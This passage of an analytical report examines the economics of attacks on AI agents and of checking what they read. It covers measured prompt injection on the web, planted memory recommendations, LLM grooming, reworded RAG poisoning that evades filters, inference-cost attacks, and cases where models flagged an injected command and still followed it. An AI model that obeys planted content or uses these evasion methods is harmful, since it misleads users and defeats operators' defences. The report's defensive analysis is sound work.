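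A shared weakness attracts competitors, however. If several sellers use the same trick on the same question, they divide the same customers. In the password manager example, three sellers splitting the $7,440 total would get $2,480 each and make a small profit. A fourth would bring the average down to $1,860, less than each of them spent. Florêncio and Herley similarly argue that victims who always fall for an attack are worth little to any one attacker, because every attacker reaches them. A model's owner can also fix a weakness in it for everybody, but nobody can do the same for weaknesses in two billion people.

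An attack on an agent must therefore still earn more than it costs, but more attacks can do so. Attackers are most likely to profit from products that people ask for by category, on subjects where the attacker has few rivals and can keep the payment.

### What people have found on the live web

Two large searches of the web found thousands of planted commands, but few had much to do with money. This suggests that planting commands is not yet a good business, because if it were, the web should contain many well-made ones.

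In April 2026 Google reported on a search for prompt injections in Common Crawl, whose monthly snapshots hold two to three billion pages. Software picked out typical phrases, Google's Gemini model judged what each passage was for, and people checked the results. Most of the initial matches were articles about prompt injection. The real injections included pranks, requests for more helpful summaries, attempts to make assistants promote a business, and traps for unwanted crawlers, including one that sent them to a page that never finished loading. Google found few attempts to steal data, and some commands to delete the user's files that it thought unlikely to work. Hardly anyone was using the more advanced methods that security researchers had published in 2025.

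The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. At that pace it would triple in a year. But Google gave no absolute numbers, so the increase could be from 50 pages to 66. Google expects more and better attacks, because agents are becoming more valuable targets and attackers can use AI to automate their work. The forecast is reasonable, but the search is only weak evidence for it.

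*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) gives the counts that Google left out. The researchers searched 1.2 billion web addresses, about half of the October 2025 Common Crawl archive, for 3,963 phrases, and added results from two services that scan internet-connected machines. After checking 31,206 matches, they confirmed 15,387 injections on 11,722 pages. In the Common Crawl part, about eight pages in a million contained an injection. The researchers sorted the injections by apparent purpose, counting some under more than one.

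| Apparent purpose | Injections |
|---|---|
| Disrupting AI systems, mostly by making them produce rubbish | 8,894 |
| Preventing reuse of personal data or copyrighted text | 4,093 |
| Revealing whether a visitor is an AI | 3,096 |
| Unclear | 2,632 |
| Promoting a product, source or person | 1,521 |
| Stealing hidden instructions or secrets | 13 |

Promotion is the category most likely to make money, and it accounts for about a tenth of the total. The 1,521 promotional injections include 48 in which job applicants praise themselves to screening software. Many of the injections in other categories stem from a dispute between website owners and the companies that collect their text. About 80% of all the injections were in material that the site's operator had published.

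To test whether the commands work, Khodayari and colleagues took 100 of them and asked 13 models to summarise the pages they came from, each in four formats, for a total of 5,200 runs. The models obeyed in 81 runs, or 1.6%. Small models that received plain text obeyed most often, at 8%, because removing the page's code also removes the signs that a passage was invisible to human readers. Closed commercial models obeyed in 0.6% of runs. Some of the low rates reflect errors rather than resistance. When models received the complete server response, they obeyed in 0.2% of runs and produced an error in 25.8%, usually because the page was too long. In six runs, a model pointed out the malicious command but still followed it.

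Many of the commands are also old. Of the pages that the researchers could find in an archive from a year earlier, 65.8% already contained an injection. Fifty-four templates account for 95% of the cases, but reuse alone is little evidence of organised tooling, since website owners and pranksters also copy from one another. One of the most common templates in Khodayari and colleagues' data appears on 1,018 sites and only tells the AI to repeat a fixed phrase for ever. Researchers at the security company Forcepoint, quoted in Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, do take templates shared across several domains as a sign of organised tooling, and they may be right about the pages they studied.

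Attackers have since tried to get money more directly, and in July 2026 the security company Zscaler reported finding pages that sought payments from AI agents. Such a page shows what its author wants, but it causes a loss only if an agent that can spend money obeys it and nobody reverses the payment. Neither Google nor Khodayari and colleagues report a confirmed financial loss, although their searches of web pages could not have detected one.

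Both searches would also miss content attacks, because they looked for phrases such as an order to ignore earlier instructions, which content attacks don't contain. Neither search would have matched the Apollo-9 articles, for example. In Chen and colleagues' tests, false sources that agreed with each other worked far better than hidden commands, so an attacker who wants sales has good reason to avoid commands. Competent injections may be rare on the web partly because commercial attackers are using other methods.

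### Companies that already have something to sell

The clearest evidence of a commercial motive comes from ordinary companies. Microsoft's 2026 report found 31 businesses trying to plant recommendations in assistants' memory and counted no fraudsters among them. This makes sense if the main difficulty is turning influence into money, because a real business already has a product, a shop and a payment account. Customers who buy on a recommendation may never learn why they received it.

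In the password manager example, an established company would avoid the $2,000 in fixed costs that the fraudulent seller has to pay, and would spend only $120 on the three pages. The last row of the table assumes that the attack works on 2.3% of tasks and that one user in four then follows the recommendation.

| Exposed tasks that end in a sale | New fraudulent seller | Established company |
|---|---|---|
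| 24.8% | $5,320 profit | $7,320 profit |
| 2.3% | $1,430 loss | $570 profit |
| 0.6% | $1,950 loss | $52 profit |

Models that resist most attacks may therefore drive out pure fraudsters long before they discourage a company with a mediocre product. The table overstates the company's gain because some of those customers would have bought the product anyway, and it omits the risk to a known company's reputation if someone exposes the trick. Microsoft counted attempts, so its figure does not show how many sales the planted memory entries produce.

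Prices in the GEO market also don't show whether buyers profit. Chinese sellers charge up to 32,800 yuan for three months, which shows that buyers expect a return. But the agency collects its fee whether or not the client sells more wristbands, just as a seller of spam delivery got paid even if the pharmacy's emails produced no orders. Some buyers may find after three months that they have lost money, but the market can survive for quite a while if new buyers replace them.

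### Buyers who do not need revenue

Florêncio and Herley leave out attackers who want something other than money, such as revenge or fame. This omission is serious for planted content, because governments and political movements have long paid to influence what people read. For these funders, V is whatever a changed answer is worth to the person who sets the budget. A campaign can continue for years without earning anything, as long as its funder believes it works. A contractor who is paid by the article has little reason to check whether it does.

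The best-known case is the Pravda network, the group of pro-Kremlin websites whose pages DFRLab traced into Common Crawl. Its sites republish enormous numbers of articles but attract few human readers, so several researchers suspected that the intended audience was AI systems. The practice is now known as "LLM grooming", and two tests of whether it works produced very different results.

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested ten leading chatbots in March 2025. It asked each chatbot about 15 false claims that the Pravda network had spread, putting each claim in three ways: as a neutral question, as a question that assumed the claim was true, and as a request from someone who wanted to spread it. About 33% of the answers repeated the false claim, and some cited Pravda articles.

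*LLMs Grooming or Data Voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025, Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review) found much less. The researchers collected 416 answers from four chatbots. Only 5% repeated disinformation and 8% referred to the network's sites, usually with a warning that the source was disputed or unreliable. The references appeared mainly in answers on subjects that reputable outlets had hardly covered. The researchers call these gaps data voids and argue that these voids explain the results better than a successful campaign to corrupt the models.

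The choice of questions could account for most of the difference. Imagine a chatbot that repeats a falsehood 40% of the time when the only coverage comes from the network, and 2% of the time when good coverage exists. An audit with 80% of its questions on subjects that only the network covers would report a rate of about 32%, while an audit with 8% would report about 5%. NewsGuard started from claims that the network was known to promote, and wrote a third of its prompts as a propagandist might, so its figure describes how chatbots respond to prompts likely to draw out those claims. The lower figure is probably closer to what an ordinary user would meet, although it comes from a small audit. The two tests also used different sets of chatbots, so the questions may not account for the whole gap, and newer models have since replaced those chatbots.

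The network can still do harm through data voids, because an attacker can look for them or create one by inventing a story that no newspaper has any reason to cover, as Germain did with the hot dog ranking. In the profit sum, p is then high, but q is low because few people ask about subjects that nobody covers. The value of such a campaign depends on whether many people later ask about the invented story. Neither audit measured that, or whether users who read a false answer believed it.

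A buyer like this will not stop when sales are poor, so cutting off revenue has little effect. Raising the cost of publishing still has some effect, because a fixed budget then pays for fewer articles. Filling the voids with accurate pages can also work, but somebody has to pay for those pages and guess which subjects will need them.

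## What it costs to check what an agent reads

An operator can have software check a page before its agent relies on it. Schlichtkrull argues that agents should borrow methods from automated fact-checking, which researchers developed mainly to help journalists. The cost depends on how many claims a page makes, how hard the evidence is to find and whether public sources can settle them.

### What a check involves

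In *VEX-Bench*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) had language models write false news articles and estimated what it cost an AI agent to check them. One article, about a Federal Reserve meeting in March 2024, mixes a real decision to hold interest rates with wrong economic figures and an invented dissenting vote.

The checker first has to find the claims. The article contains more than 20 figures in five paragraphs, along with quotations and job titles, and a checker with a limited budget has to decide which of them matter. For a shopping agent, for example, a seller's refund terms should matter more than the year the company was founded.

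The checker then searches for evidence. One official Federal Reserve page shows that the vote was unanimous, which disproves the claim of a dissent. The inflation figure of 3.8% takes more work to check, because the number is real but excludes food and energy, and overall inflation was 3.2%. *Standing on the Shoulders of Giants* (Chen, He and Li, 2026) reports that automated checkers reach the right verdict 54% to 73% of the time when they search for their own evidence, compared with more than 81% when people supply it.

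Judging a source is separate work from checking the details in an article. All nine people, institutions and contact details that the agent looked up in the Federal Reserve article were real, so a checker that verified only those details would have found nothing wrong. But an agent can learn a lot from a publisher's record. The 19 models in Schlichtkrull's test passed on an average of 88% of misleading documents without help, 39% when they also saw a refutation and 15% when they saw a warning about the source instead. The warning worked better than the refutation on every model. It also costs less per page because it applies to everything the source publishes, although an attacker can escape a bad record by buying a new domain.

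Finally, a web search can't settle some claims. The article cites a Goldman Sachs note to clients, which the public may be unable to read. To check whether a real wristband's maker exaggerates its battery life, somebody may have to buy one and wear it. Paying a professional doesn't always settle a claim either. *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) cites a test on 188 social media posts in which professional fact-checkers agreed with one another 59.3% of the time. Grok-3, an AI model, agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time.

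### Eighteen cents to check an article

VEX-Bench contains 5,880 articles on 60 topics in areas such as health, politics and finance. Seven models wrote them in response to seven published methods for getting models to produce misinformation. With each method, each model wrote two articles per topic, one from scratch and one that distorted a true article.

The checking agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 with web search. It had instructions to extract 10 to 20 claims from each article and support its verdicts with quoted evidence. The researchers measured writing costs directly but estimated checking costs from the length of the agent's transcripts and the number of searches, at 2.5 cents per search.

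| Model that wrote the article | Writing (cents) | Checking (cents) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.34 | 15.48 | 3.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.38 | 17.89 | 13.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.24 | 16.87 | 13.6 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 1.11 | 16.61 | 15.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.07 | 16.76 | 15.7 |
| Qwen3.5-Flash | 0.14 | 20.67 | 147.2 |
| Grok-4.1-Fast | 0.13 | 21.60 | 169.0 |
| Average | 1.45 | 17.86 | 12.4 |

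Search fees averaged 11.46 cents per check, about two-thirds of the bill, and model fees made up the other 6.40 cents. Cheaper models would therefore reduce only the smaller part of the bill. Even if the model were free, a check would still cost nearly eight times as much as the article.

The ratios vary widely almost entirely because of the price of writing. The most expensive model costs 33 times as much per article as the cheapest, while the cost of checking varies by only about 40%. Grok-4.1-Fast's ratio of 169 is therefore high mainly because the model is very cheap, as its articles are only slightly harder to check than the others.

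The distorted articles are a particular problem for a checker that samples claims to save money. About 96% of the claims in the original articles had support, and 83% still did after distortion with one of the writing methods. A checker that tested three random claims from such an article would find support for all three more than half the time.

### What the ratio leaves out

The ratio of 12.4 compares the cost of checking an article with the cost of writing it, and leaves out the cost of publishing. An attacker who pays to publish at the Chinese prices used in the Apollo-9 estimate spends about $4.34 to $13.08 per article, which is 24 to 73 times the cost of one check.

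Several other assumptions make checking look expensive relative to writing. The search fee is a list price, and a company that runs its own search engine would pay less. If searches cost a tenth as much, the average check would cost about 7.5 cents and the ratio would fall to about 5. The writing cost covers only usable articles, although models often refused to write them. An attacker who needs three attempts per article could pay up to three times as much, which would lower the original ratio to about 4. The calculation also assumes that defenders check every article once, but in practice they can ignore most of them.

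Other assumptions understate the cost of checking. At 2.5 cents per search, the average bill covers fewer than five searches per article, so the agent could not have run a separate search for each of 10 to 20 claims. One search for each of 15 claims would cost 37.5 cents.

The agent's bill also excludes the cost of resolving any claims the check leaves unsettled. If one article in ten needs an hour from an expert who charges $100, that adds an average of $10 per article, 56 times the agent's own bill. For medical or financial advice, the automated check may be a small part of the total cost.

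Huang and colleagues also assume that nobody has manipulated the search results. A checker that looked up the Apollo-9 wristband could have found up to 13 planted articles that supported one another. It would have needed evidence that the attacker did not control, such as a company register or a shop with the product in stock.

### Paying for the same check a thousand times

An attacker publishes a page once, but thousands of agents may read it. Ma (2026), in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation*, describes the same problem with scientific papers, where an author sets out an argument once but every reader who wants to verify it must do the work separately.

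If 1,000 agents separately check a planted page at VEX-Bench's average price, they spend $178.60 in total, while the attacker spends $4 to $13. The defenders' total passes the attacker's after somewhere between 25 and 74 checks. A single check that everyone reused would cost 18 cents, plus the cost of running an institution that other operators trust to share the result. On these figures, defenders are at a disadvantage mainly because they repeat the same check.

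Reuse also works across pages, because misleading claims tend to recur. Schlichtkrull therefore recommends that agents search databases of past fact-checks before doing any new research. In *ClaimCheck*, Putta, Devasier and Li (2025) found that GPT-4o with web search took about a second per claim and was right 74.6% of the time, partly because it could find published fact-checks of the same claims. They regard this as a flaw in the comparison, since it would not work on a new claim, but an agent has no reason to avoid using an existing fact-check.

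### False alarms and honest pages

Operators can cut the cost of checking by running a cheap filter over every page and checking only the pages it flags. The savings depend on the base rate, the share of pages that are planted.

Suppose a filter catches 90% of planted pages and wrongly flags 5% of honest ones. An agent service reads 100,000 pages and pays 17.86 cents to check each flagged page. These checks are always right.

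| Share of pages planted | Planted pages flagged | Honest pages flagged | Cost of checks | Cost per planted page found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9,000 | 4,500 | $2,411 | $0.27 |
| 1% | 900 | 4,950 | $1,045 | $1.16 |
| 0.1% | 90 | 4,995 | $908 | $10.09 |

When one page in a thousand is planted, more than 98% of the flags are false alarms. The total bill is lower than in the other rows, but the service pays much more for each planted page it finds. At eight pages in a million, the rate at which Khodayari and colleagues found planted commands in Common Crawl, each discovery would cost about $1,240. A filter for commands can be much more precise than this one, but a filter for false claims probably can't. Checking makes more sense for topics that attackers have a reason to target, such as product recommendations, than across the whole web.

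The operator could skip the checks and block every flagged page. In the 1% case, this would block 4,950 honest pages along with 900 planted ones, which would harm honest publishers and the users who miss their pages.

A filter may also wrongly flag some kinds of content more often than others. Lai (2026), in *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?*, asked four models to judge real news articles from their text alone. The rate at which DeepSeek-V3.2 wrongly called articles fake was 10.1 percentage points higher for entertainment stories than for serious news, and for GPT-5.2 it was 8.8 points higher. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash showed no comparable gap. Telling the model to act as a specialist in entertainment news halved DeepSeek-V3.2's false alarms but hardly reduced GPT-5.2's. An operator would therefore have to test each kind of content on each model it uses, which adds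 to the cost of the filter.

People also check a lot of material that turns out to be accurate. Wack and Warren collected 47,899 requests by X users asking Grok, the platform's AI assistant, to verify a post. Grok gave a clear verdict on 19,042 of the original posts and judged 51.4% of them true. Grok makes mistakes, but another model agreed with 84% of the "true" verdicts in a sample that it could assess. Community Notes, X's volunteer correction system, cannot display a note that confirms a post. Volunteers wrote 2,981 such notes on posts that users had questioned, but readers who later doubted the same posts could not see them and had to ask again.

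### Cheap screening with a fixed budget for checks

A defender with a fixed budget wants the filter to find the few pages most worth checking. Lei You (2026), in *Epistemic Throughput*, works out how much a filter can help. Applied to planted pages, the central result is:

share of checks that find a planted page ≤ p + 0.59 × √(J × K ÷ B)

Here K is the number of pages screened, B is the number checked and p is the share that are planted. J is the information, in bits, that the filter's score gives about whether a page is planted, and is zero for a useless filter.

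If 1% of 10,000 pages are planted and a defender can check 100 pages, random checks would find one planted page on average. A weak filter, with a J of 0.001 compared with about 0.08 for a perfect filter, could raise that to at most about 20. Small improvements in screening can therefore help more than a larger budget for checks. Finding 20 planted pages at random would take about 2,000 checks, which would cost $357 at VEX-Bench's average price, compared with $18 for 100 checks.

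The formula gives only an upper limit on how much screening more pages helps. Screening 40,000 pages for the same 100 checks could in principle double the filter's contribution. But if the scores follow a bell curve, the contribution grows by only about a sixth, because the top 100 pages score only about that much higher than before. Wider screening helps much more when a few pages get extreme scores, as they might if they were near copies of a known scam.

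Lei You's model also assumes that nobody is trying to fool the filter. Attackers who know how a filter works can adjust their pages until it accepts them, so its accuracy on old attacks overstates its value against new ones.

An attacker can also waste the checking budget with pages that look important. Huang and colleagues had GPT-5.2 score the VEX-Bench articles on features that fact-checkers use to decide what to check first, such as how much harm a false claim could do and how authoritative the sources appear. The model also scored how much work each check would take, and the checking agent left more claims unresolved in articles where that score was higher. An article can therefore seem urgent enough to check but contain claims that the agent can't resolve.

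Readers who check selectively may not lose much. In *PA-User* (Zerhoudi, 2026), simulated readers with limited effort verified 34.5% of search results, compared with 70.2% for readers without a limit. Halving the number of checks raised a measure of harmful mistakes by only four percentage points. But Zerhoudi assumed how good the readers were at spotting falsehoods, so this is weak evidence about real agents.

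The cheapest defence is a sentence in the agent's instructions warning that sources may be unreliable. *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* tested this on groups of agents that had all received a false passage. The warning improved accuracy in eight of nine combinations of model and task, by up to 18 percentage points when the agents voted on the answer. The warning had no clear effect when the passage was true. An extra agent that listed unsupported claims before the vote was more expensive and did not help.

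### How far AI lowers the cost of checking

AI has also made checking much cheaper, though this is easy to miss when the cost of checking is compared with the price of AI writing. Suppose a person takes two hours to check an article and earns $30 an hour. When a copywriter charged $50 for the article, checking cost 1.2 times as much as writing. If AI writes the article for 1.45 cents and a person still checks it, the ratio rises to about 4,100. If an AI agent also does the checking, the ratio falls to about 12. The wage and hours are assumptions, but the ratio would fall steeply under any plausible values.

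Small models can do much of this checking. ClaimCheck used a model with four billion parameters, which can run on a gaming graphics card, and gave the right verdict on 76.4% of 500 real claims. It slightly outperformed an earlier system that used a model with 70 billion parameters.

Better instructions can also replace some of the spending on larger models. Chen, He and Li gave models written guidance based on the fact-checking handbook of the news agency Agence France-Presse. On nearly the same claims, with a stored collection of evidence, the results were:

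| Model | Guidance | Accuracy | Model fees per claim (cents) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | No | 69.4% | 0.07 |
| GPT-4o mini | Yes | 74.2% | 0.43 |
| GPT-4o | No | 70.8% | 1.11 |
| GPT-4o | Yes | 74.8% | 7.03 |

Moving from the small model with guidance to the large one multiplied the fees by 16 and added 0.6 percentage points. *PremiseCheck* (2026), which tests comments in peer reviews, similarly reports that breaking a comment into parts before judging it matched GPT-5.5's accuracy at about half the cost. Cheaper ways of checking single comments lost accuracy.

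These accuracy figures are less impressive than they look. About 61% of the claims in ClaimCheck's test were false, so a program that called every claim false would have scored about 61%. Chen, He and Li's system was between 47% and 63% accurate when it had to search the open web for evidence on a different set of claims. Models newer than GPT-4o may search better, but they may not help much when the evidence itself is poor, since DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a much newer model, scored only 76.9% with the stored evidence.

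*Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (2025) also found that reasoning and web search were not enough to make 15 models reliable when tested against the verdicts of the fact-checking site PolitiFact. The models needed relevant summaries that somebody had selected for them, so automated checking still depends partly on evidence that people have paid to collect.

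A 2025 contest was stricter. Systems had to use open models and check each claim in under a minute, and a correct verdict counted only if the system had also found adequate evidence (*Team HUMANE at AVeriTeC 2025*, 2025). The winner, described in *AIC CTU@FEVER 8* (2025), scored 33% and took 54 seconds per claim, while the fastest entry scored 20% and took seven seconds. An operator that wants a record of why its agent trusted a page should expect results closer to these scores than to the 76%.

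Checking also takes time. At 50 seconds per claim, an agent that checked ten claims in turn would keep its user waiting for more than eight minutes. Checking them all at once would take about a minute and cost the same. A minute is a reasonable wait before buying a washing machine, but a long one for the answer to a simple question.

Ma doubts that better AI will close the gap between writing and checking, because a better generator can produce many more papers while a better verifier still has to examine each one. This argument is strong for scientific papers, where a reviewer may have to reconstruct a long chain of reasoning, but weaker for a product page with three important claims, which an agent may be able to check for a few cents. But AI will not make it much cheaper to obtain evidence that nobody has published, such as how long the wristband's battery lasts.

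## How attackers and defenders respond to each other

An operator does not have to check every page, because attackers stop planting content once checks catch it often enough to make it unprofitable. But when attackers stop, the checks find nothing, and the operator is tempted to save money by cutting them, which brings the attackers back. Economists call this an inspection game, and ticket inspectors and tax auditors face the same problem.

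### How often an operator has to check

Suppose an attacker pays c to make and place each bad item and gains G if it gets through. The operator checks a share r of all items, at a cost of k each, and a check catches a bad item with probability d. If an item is caught, the attacker gains nothing from it and pays a penalty P, such as a fine or a forfeited deposit. Each bad item that gets through costs the operator L.

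The attacker's average profit per bad item is:

G − c − r × d × (G + P)

This falls to zero when the operator checks the following share of items:

r = (G − c) ÷ (d × (G + P))

One more check costs the operator k and prevents an average loss of d × L if the item is bad. Checks therefore pay for themselves only when the share of bad items is at least:

bad share = k ÷ (d × L)

In equilibrium, where neither side gains by changing its behaviour, both formulas hold.

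Let k be $0.18, about the average price of a check in VEX-Bench, and assume that L is $20, d is 0.9 and G is $6. The bad share is then 1%. The necessary rate of checking depends on the attacker's costs:

| Cost of a bad item (c) | Share to check, no penalty | Share to check, $6 penalty |
|---|---|---|
| $5.00 | 19% | 9% |
| $2.00 | 74% | 37% |
| $0.60 | 100% | 50% |
| $0.01 | 111% | 55% |

An attacker pays roughly $5 per item to buy space on a Chinese publishing site, but about a cent to post AI-generated text on a free platform. At one cent per item and with no penalty, the operator would have to check 111% of items to make the attack unprofitable, which is impossible. Even if it checks every item, one bad item in ten gets through, so the attacker earns an average of 60 cents for every cent spent.

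When a bad item cost an attacker $5, that cost was the main deterrent. Now that it can cost a cent, detection and penalties have to deter attackers instead. Without a penalty, the operator would have to check every item and catch 99.8% of the bad ones. With a penalty of 66 cents, it would still have to check every item, but catching the original 90% would be enough. An operator that checks only one item in ten needs a penalty of about $61, and one that checks one in a hundred needs about $660.

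A heavier penalty does not reduce the bad share in equilibrium, because the operator responds by checking less until the share is back at 1%. Cheaper checks do reduce it. Halving the checking cost k, for example, brings it down to 0.5%. The share also depends on how much of the loss the operator bears. If users bear $18 of the $20, the operator will tolerate a bad share of 10%.

The operator can do better by committing to a checking rate in advance. With a $6 penalty and one-cent items, checking slightly more than 55% of items makes planting unprofitable and costs about 10 cents per item. Checks and remaining losses come to 20 cents per item in the equilibrium where 1% of items are bad. The commitment is hard to keep because a manager who sees months of checks find nothing will want to cut the budget.

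Committing first brings no advantage when one side's gain is always proportional to the other side's loss, according to *Resource-Aware Intrusion Detection in Infrastructure Networks* (2026), which studies defenders who can monitor only part of a computer network. That condition does not hold for checking web pages, because the money an operator spends on checks does not go to the attacker. *MEMSAD* (2026) applies the commit-first version of the contest to agents' stored memory. The defender sets a detector's threshold, and the attacker then chooses what to plant. The paper proves that an equilibrium exists, but that equilibrium need not be good for the defender. In the paper's tests, a combination of detectors stopped all three attacks.

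### Where the model breaks down

The model assumes that every bad item earns the same amount, but G falls as more attackers divide the same customers, as in the password manager example. This crowding makes expensive attacks unprofitable much sooner than cheap ones. Suppose all bad items share a fixed amount of money. If an item costs $5 and nobody checks, a 20% increase in bad items lowers G from $6 to $5 and removes the profit. If an item costs a cent, planting stays profitable until the number of bad items has grown 60-fold, even if everything is checked.

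Items also differ in how much they can earn an attacker. With one-cent items and a $6 penalty, the operator has to check 16% of the pages that could earn an attacker $1, 55% of those that could earn $6 and 93% of those that could earn $30. Above about $54, checking every page is not enough. The operator can save money by checking pages at different rates. If only one page in ten could earn an attacker $6 and the rest could earn nothing, checking 55% of the $6 pages costs one cent per page overall, compared with ten cents for checking 55% of all pages. But attackers who learn which pages escape checks can move their claims there, for instance by recommending a product in a travel article.

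Attackers can also raise the cost of checking. *Inference Cost Attacks for Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) found that planted documents could make systems use up to 13.12 times as many tokens, the units of text that model providers charge for, while the answers stayed correct. If the model fees in an 18-cent check rose by the same factor, the check would cost about 95 cents and the operator would tolerate a bad share of 5.3%. That is a worst case, and an operator can limit the tokens used on each page.

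The formulas leave out honest pages that a check wrongly rejects. If it rejects 5% of honest pages and each mistake costs the operator $1, the tolerable bad share rises to about 1.3%. The formulas also assume that the attacker can be made to pay the penalty. For an attacker who can return under a new name, P is close to zero.

### Making attackers buy several sources

An operator can raise the attacker's cost, c, by having its agents act only on claims that several independent sources support. In the table above, an attacker with a single $2 page forces the operator to check 74% of items if there is no penalty. If agents require three sources and each costs $2, the attacker has to spend $6, which equals the whole gain, so the operator needs no checks. This protection is lost if agents count three rewritten copies as three sources, because the attacker then spends only three cents.

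Attackers can get past simple filters by rewording their planted passages. Lee and Kim (2026), in *A Failure-Mode Benchmark for Polymorphic Sybil Poisoning in RAG*, gave Qwen2.5-72B, an older model, ten passages per question, six of them planted. The model gave the attacker's answer 4.0% of the time when the six were nearly identical and 22.8% of the time when their wording varied. A filter for overlapping words caught all of the near-identical groups and none of the reworded ones. A filter that compared meanings caught 85.8% of the reworded groups and wrongly flagged 1.8% of honest pairs of passages on the same topic. Raising its detection rate to 98.6% raised the false alarms to 12.1%. Even with the near-identical copies, only 16.4% of the model's answers were correct, because it often declined to answer or gave some other wrong answer. That might satisfy a saboteur, but not a seller who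 needs the model to give a particular answer.

No method based only on what reports say can always tell whether they rest on independent evidence. Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, compares two groups of three analysts who predict a firm's default. In the first group, one analyst uses the firm's accounts, another its bank payments and the third its suppliers. In the second, all three rely on the same credit report. The two groups could write identical reports, yet the first deserves more confidence. A rule based only on the reports must treat both groups alike, so it will be wrong about at least one.

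Bara then tested this with more than 20,000 calls to a language model. The aggregation method treated every report as independent and produced a range for the quantity in question. With one report on a source, the range contained the true value 94.0% of the time. With 32 reports on the same source, it did so only 26.3% of the time, because the method became more certain without learning much. In a simple version of the model, n reports whose errors have a correlation of ρ are worth this many independent ones:

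n ÷ (1 + ρ × (n − 1))

At a correlation of 0.7, ten reports are worth 1.4 independent ones, and no number of reports is worth more than 1.43.

Operators can make the mistake of counting five of their own agents as five separate sources when all five have read the same page. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026), agents read a shared feed of evidence. They accepted rumours more than half the time even after a majority vote, and also after review by a judge that could see the original material.

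The effect of the number of publishers is less clear. Boots (2026), in *Networked Synthetic Social Engineering on the Web*, showed a small model, Qwen3-4B, three different reports that all relied on one unsupported claim. The model treated the claim as verified 75.0% of the time when one publisher had issued all three reports and 78.3% when several had, a difference too small to support a conclusion. Chen and colleagues, by contrast, found that extra sources made attacks on Gemini-3-Flash much more successful. The results may differ because Boots varied only the number of publishers, not the number of reports. If so, attackers mainly need varied texts, which are nearly free, and can spend less on separate publishers. But Boots's model accepted the claim so often from one publisher that adding more had little room to raise the rate.

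Some defences come with a mathematical guarantee as long as the number of planted documents stays below a limit. *RAGSentinel* (2026) assumes that planted documents make up less than half of those retrieved, so an attacker has to plant at least five of ten results to defeat that assumption. *PRA-RAG* (2026) compares all possible groups of a given size, and one planted document spoils every group that contains it. With ten documents in groups of three, one planted document spoils 36 of the 120 groups. Two spoil 64, which is a majority, so the guarantee no longer applies. However, *Through the Stealth Lens* (2025) notes that an attack is harder to hide when it uses fewer corrupted documents.

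Requiring corroboration multiplies the attacker's costs only when genuine pages compete for the same places or the operator can verify that sources are separate. *Poisoned Playbooks* (2026), which studies AI agents that do security work, finds that comparing several sources fails when no correct document exists, because the agent retrieves more versions of the same weak evidence. This was true of the Apollo-9 wristband when the insider asked about it by name. A strict corroboration rule would also exclude an honest company whose new product nobody has reviewed yet.

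### When sellers compete with one another

Attackers also respond to their rivals. *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models* (2024) showed experimentally that a seller could gain by manipulating a model's recommendations, but that all the sellers lost when everybody did it. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each seller does better by attacking, whatever the others do, but all would be better off if none attacked.

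Sellers who meet repeatedly might hold back for fear of retaliation. Hu (2025), in *Dynamics of Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Model-Based Search Engines*, models two sellers who share a market worth 1 in each period. An attack costs c and succeeds with probability p, and a lone successful attacker takes the whole market. If both succeed, they split a market that has shrunk to a fraction β of its value, because users trust the answers less. After one attack, both sellers attack for ever. Holding back is worthwhile only if each seller values a dollar of profit in the next period, relative to a dollar now, at no less than:

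(p − 2c) ÷ (p + (1 − β) × p²)

Suppose attacks are free and β is 0.4. If attacks succeed 25% of the time, sellers refrain from attacking only if they value next period's dollar at 87 cents or more. If a better defence cuts the success rate to 2%, the threshold rises to 99 cents, because retaliation succeeds just as rarely. The better defence therefore reduces the harm from attacks but gives sellers more reason to keep attacking. At that success rate, an attack cost of only 1% of the market would remove the incentive, since the expected gain in the first period is also 1%. As in the inspection game, a small cost or penalty has a large effect when attacks are otherwise free.

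Hu also describes "futile" defences, which cap the success rate above the level an attacker would choose anyway. If sellers value next period's dollar at 70 cents and the cost of attacking is small and fixed, the most profitable success rate is about 36%, so lowering the cap from 95% to 40% has no effect. This result deserves less weight because it assumes that both sellers use the same success rate for ever. A real seller could use the strongest attack available and change its strategy later.

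Real attack costs could be above or below the threshold. Hu takes costs of $15 to $450 from published experiments and assumes that a group of search queries earns a seller $1,000 to $100,000 per period. An attack with a 25% chance of success brings in 12.5% of the market in the first period, so a cost of $450 would deter it in the smallest market but not in the largest. In the model, sellers can see each other's attacks, and restraint would be harder to sustain if they could not. Hu suggests penalising attempts whether or not they succeed.

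Platforms have a different difficulty, because pages that manipulate a model may also be good. Xu, Guo and Xiong (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Generative Engine*, show that a platform's best penalty is proportional to B − F × ρ, where B is how much manipulated visibility a small penalty removes, F is the harm from demoting good pages and ρ is the correlation between quality and manipulation. If ρ is above B ÷ F, the platform's best choice is not to penalise manipulation at all.

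Xu and colleagues combine the penalty with a reward for verifiable facts. The platform compares a rewritten page with its earlier version and gives credit for facts that the earlier version supports and the new one makes easier to find. In simulated shopping searches with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, removing suspicious pages cut the visibility of manipulated pages by 50.2% and left it 50.8% below its level before any manipulation. The combined scheme cut it by 14.4% and left it 2.2% above that level. Xu and colleagues prefer the combined scheme because they give equal weight to stopping manipulation and preserving publishers' exposure. A platform that cared mainly about stopping manipulation would remove the suspicious pages.

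The researchers also tested what happens when the platform accepts an outside page as evidence. The attacker wrote a page supporting its own invented claims, and a substantial share of them escaped detection. The platform can avoid this by comparing a page with its earlier version, but then any falsehood in the earlier version counts as supported. For example, the maker of the Apollo-9 could have earned credit for its invented "quantum entanglement sensing" by including the claim in the earlier version.

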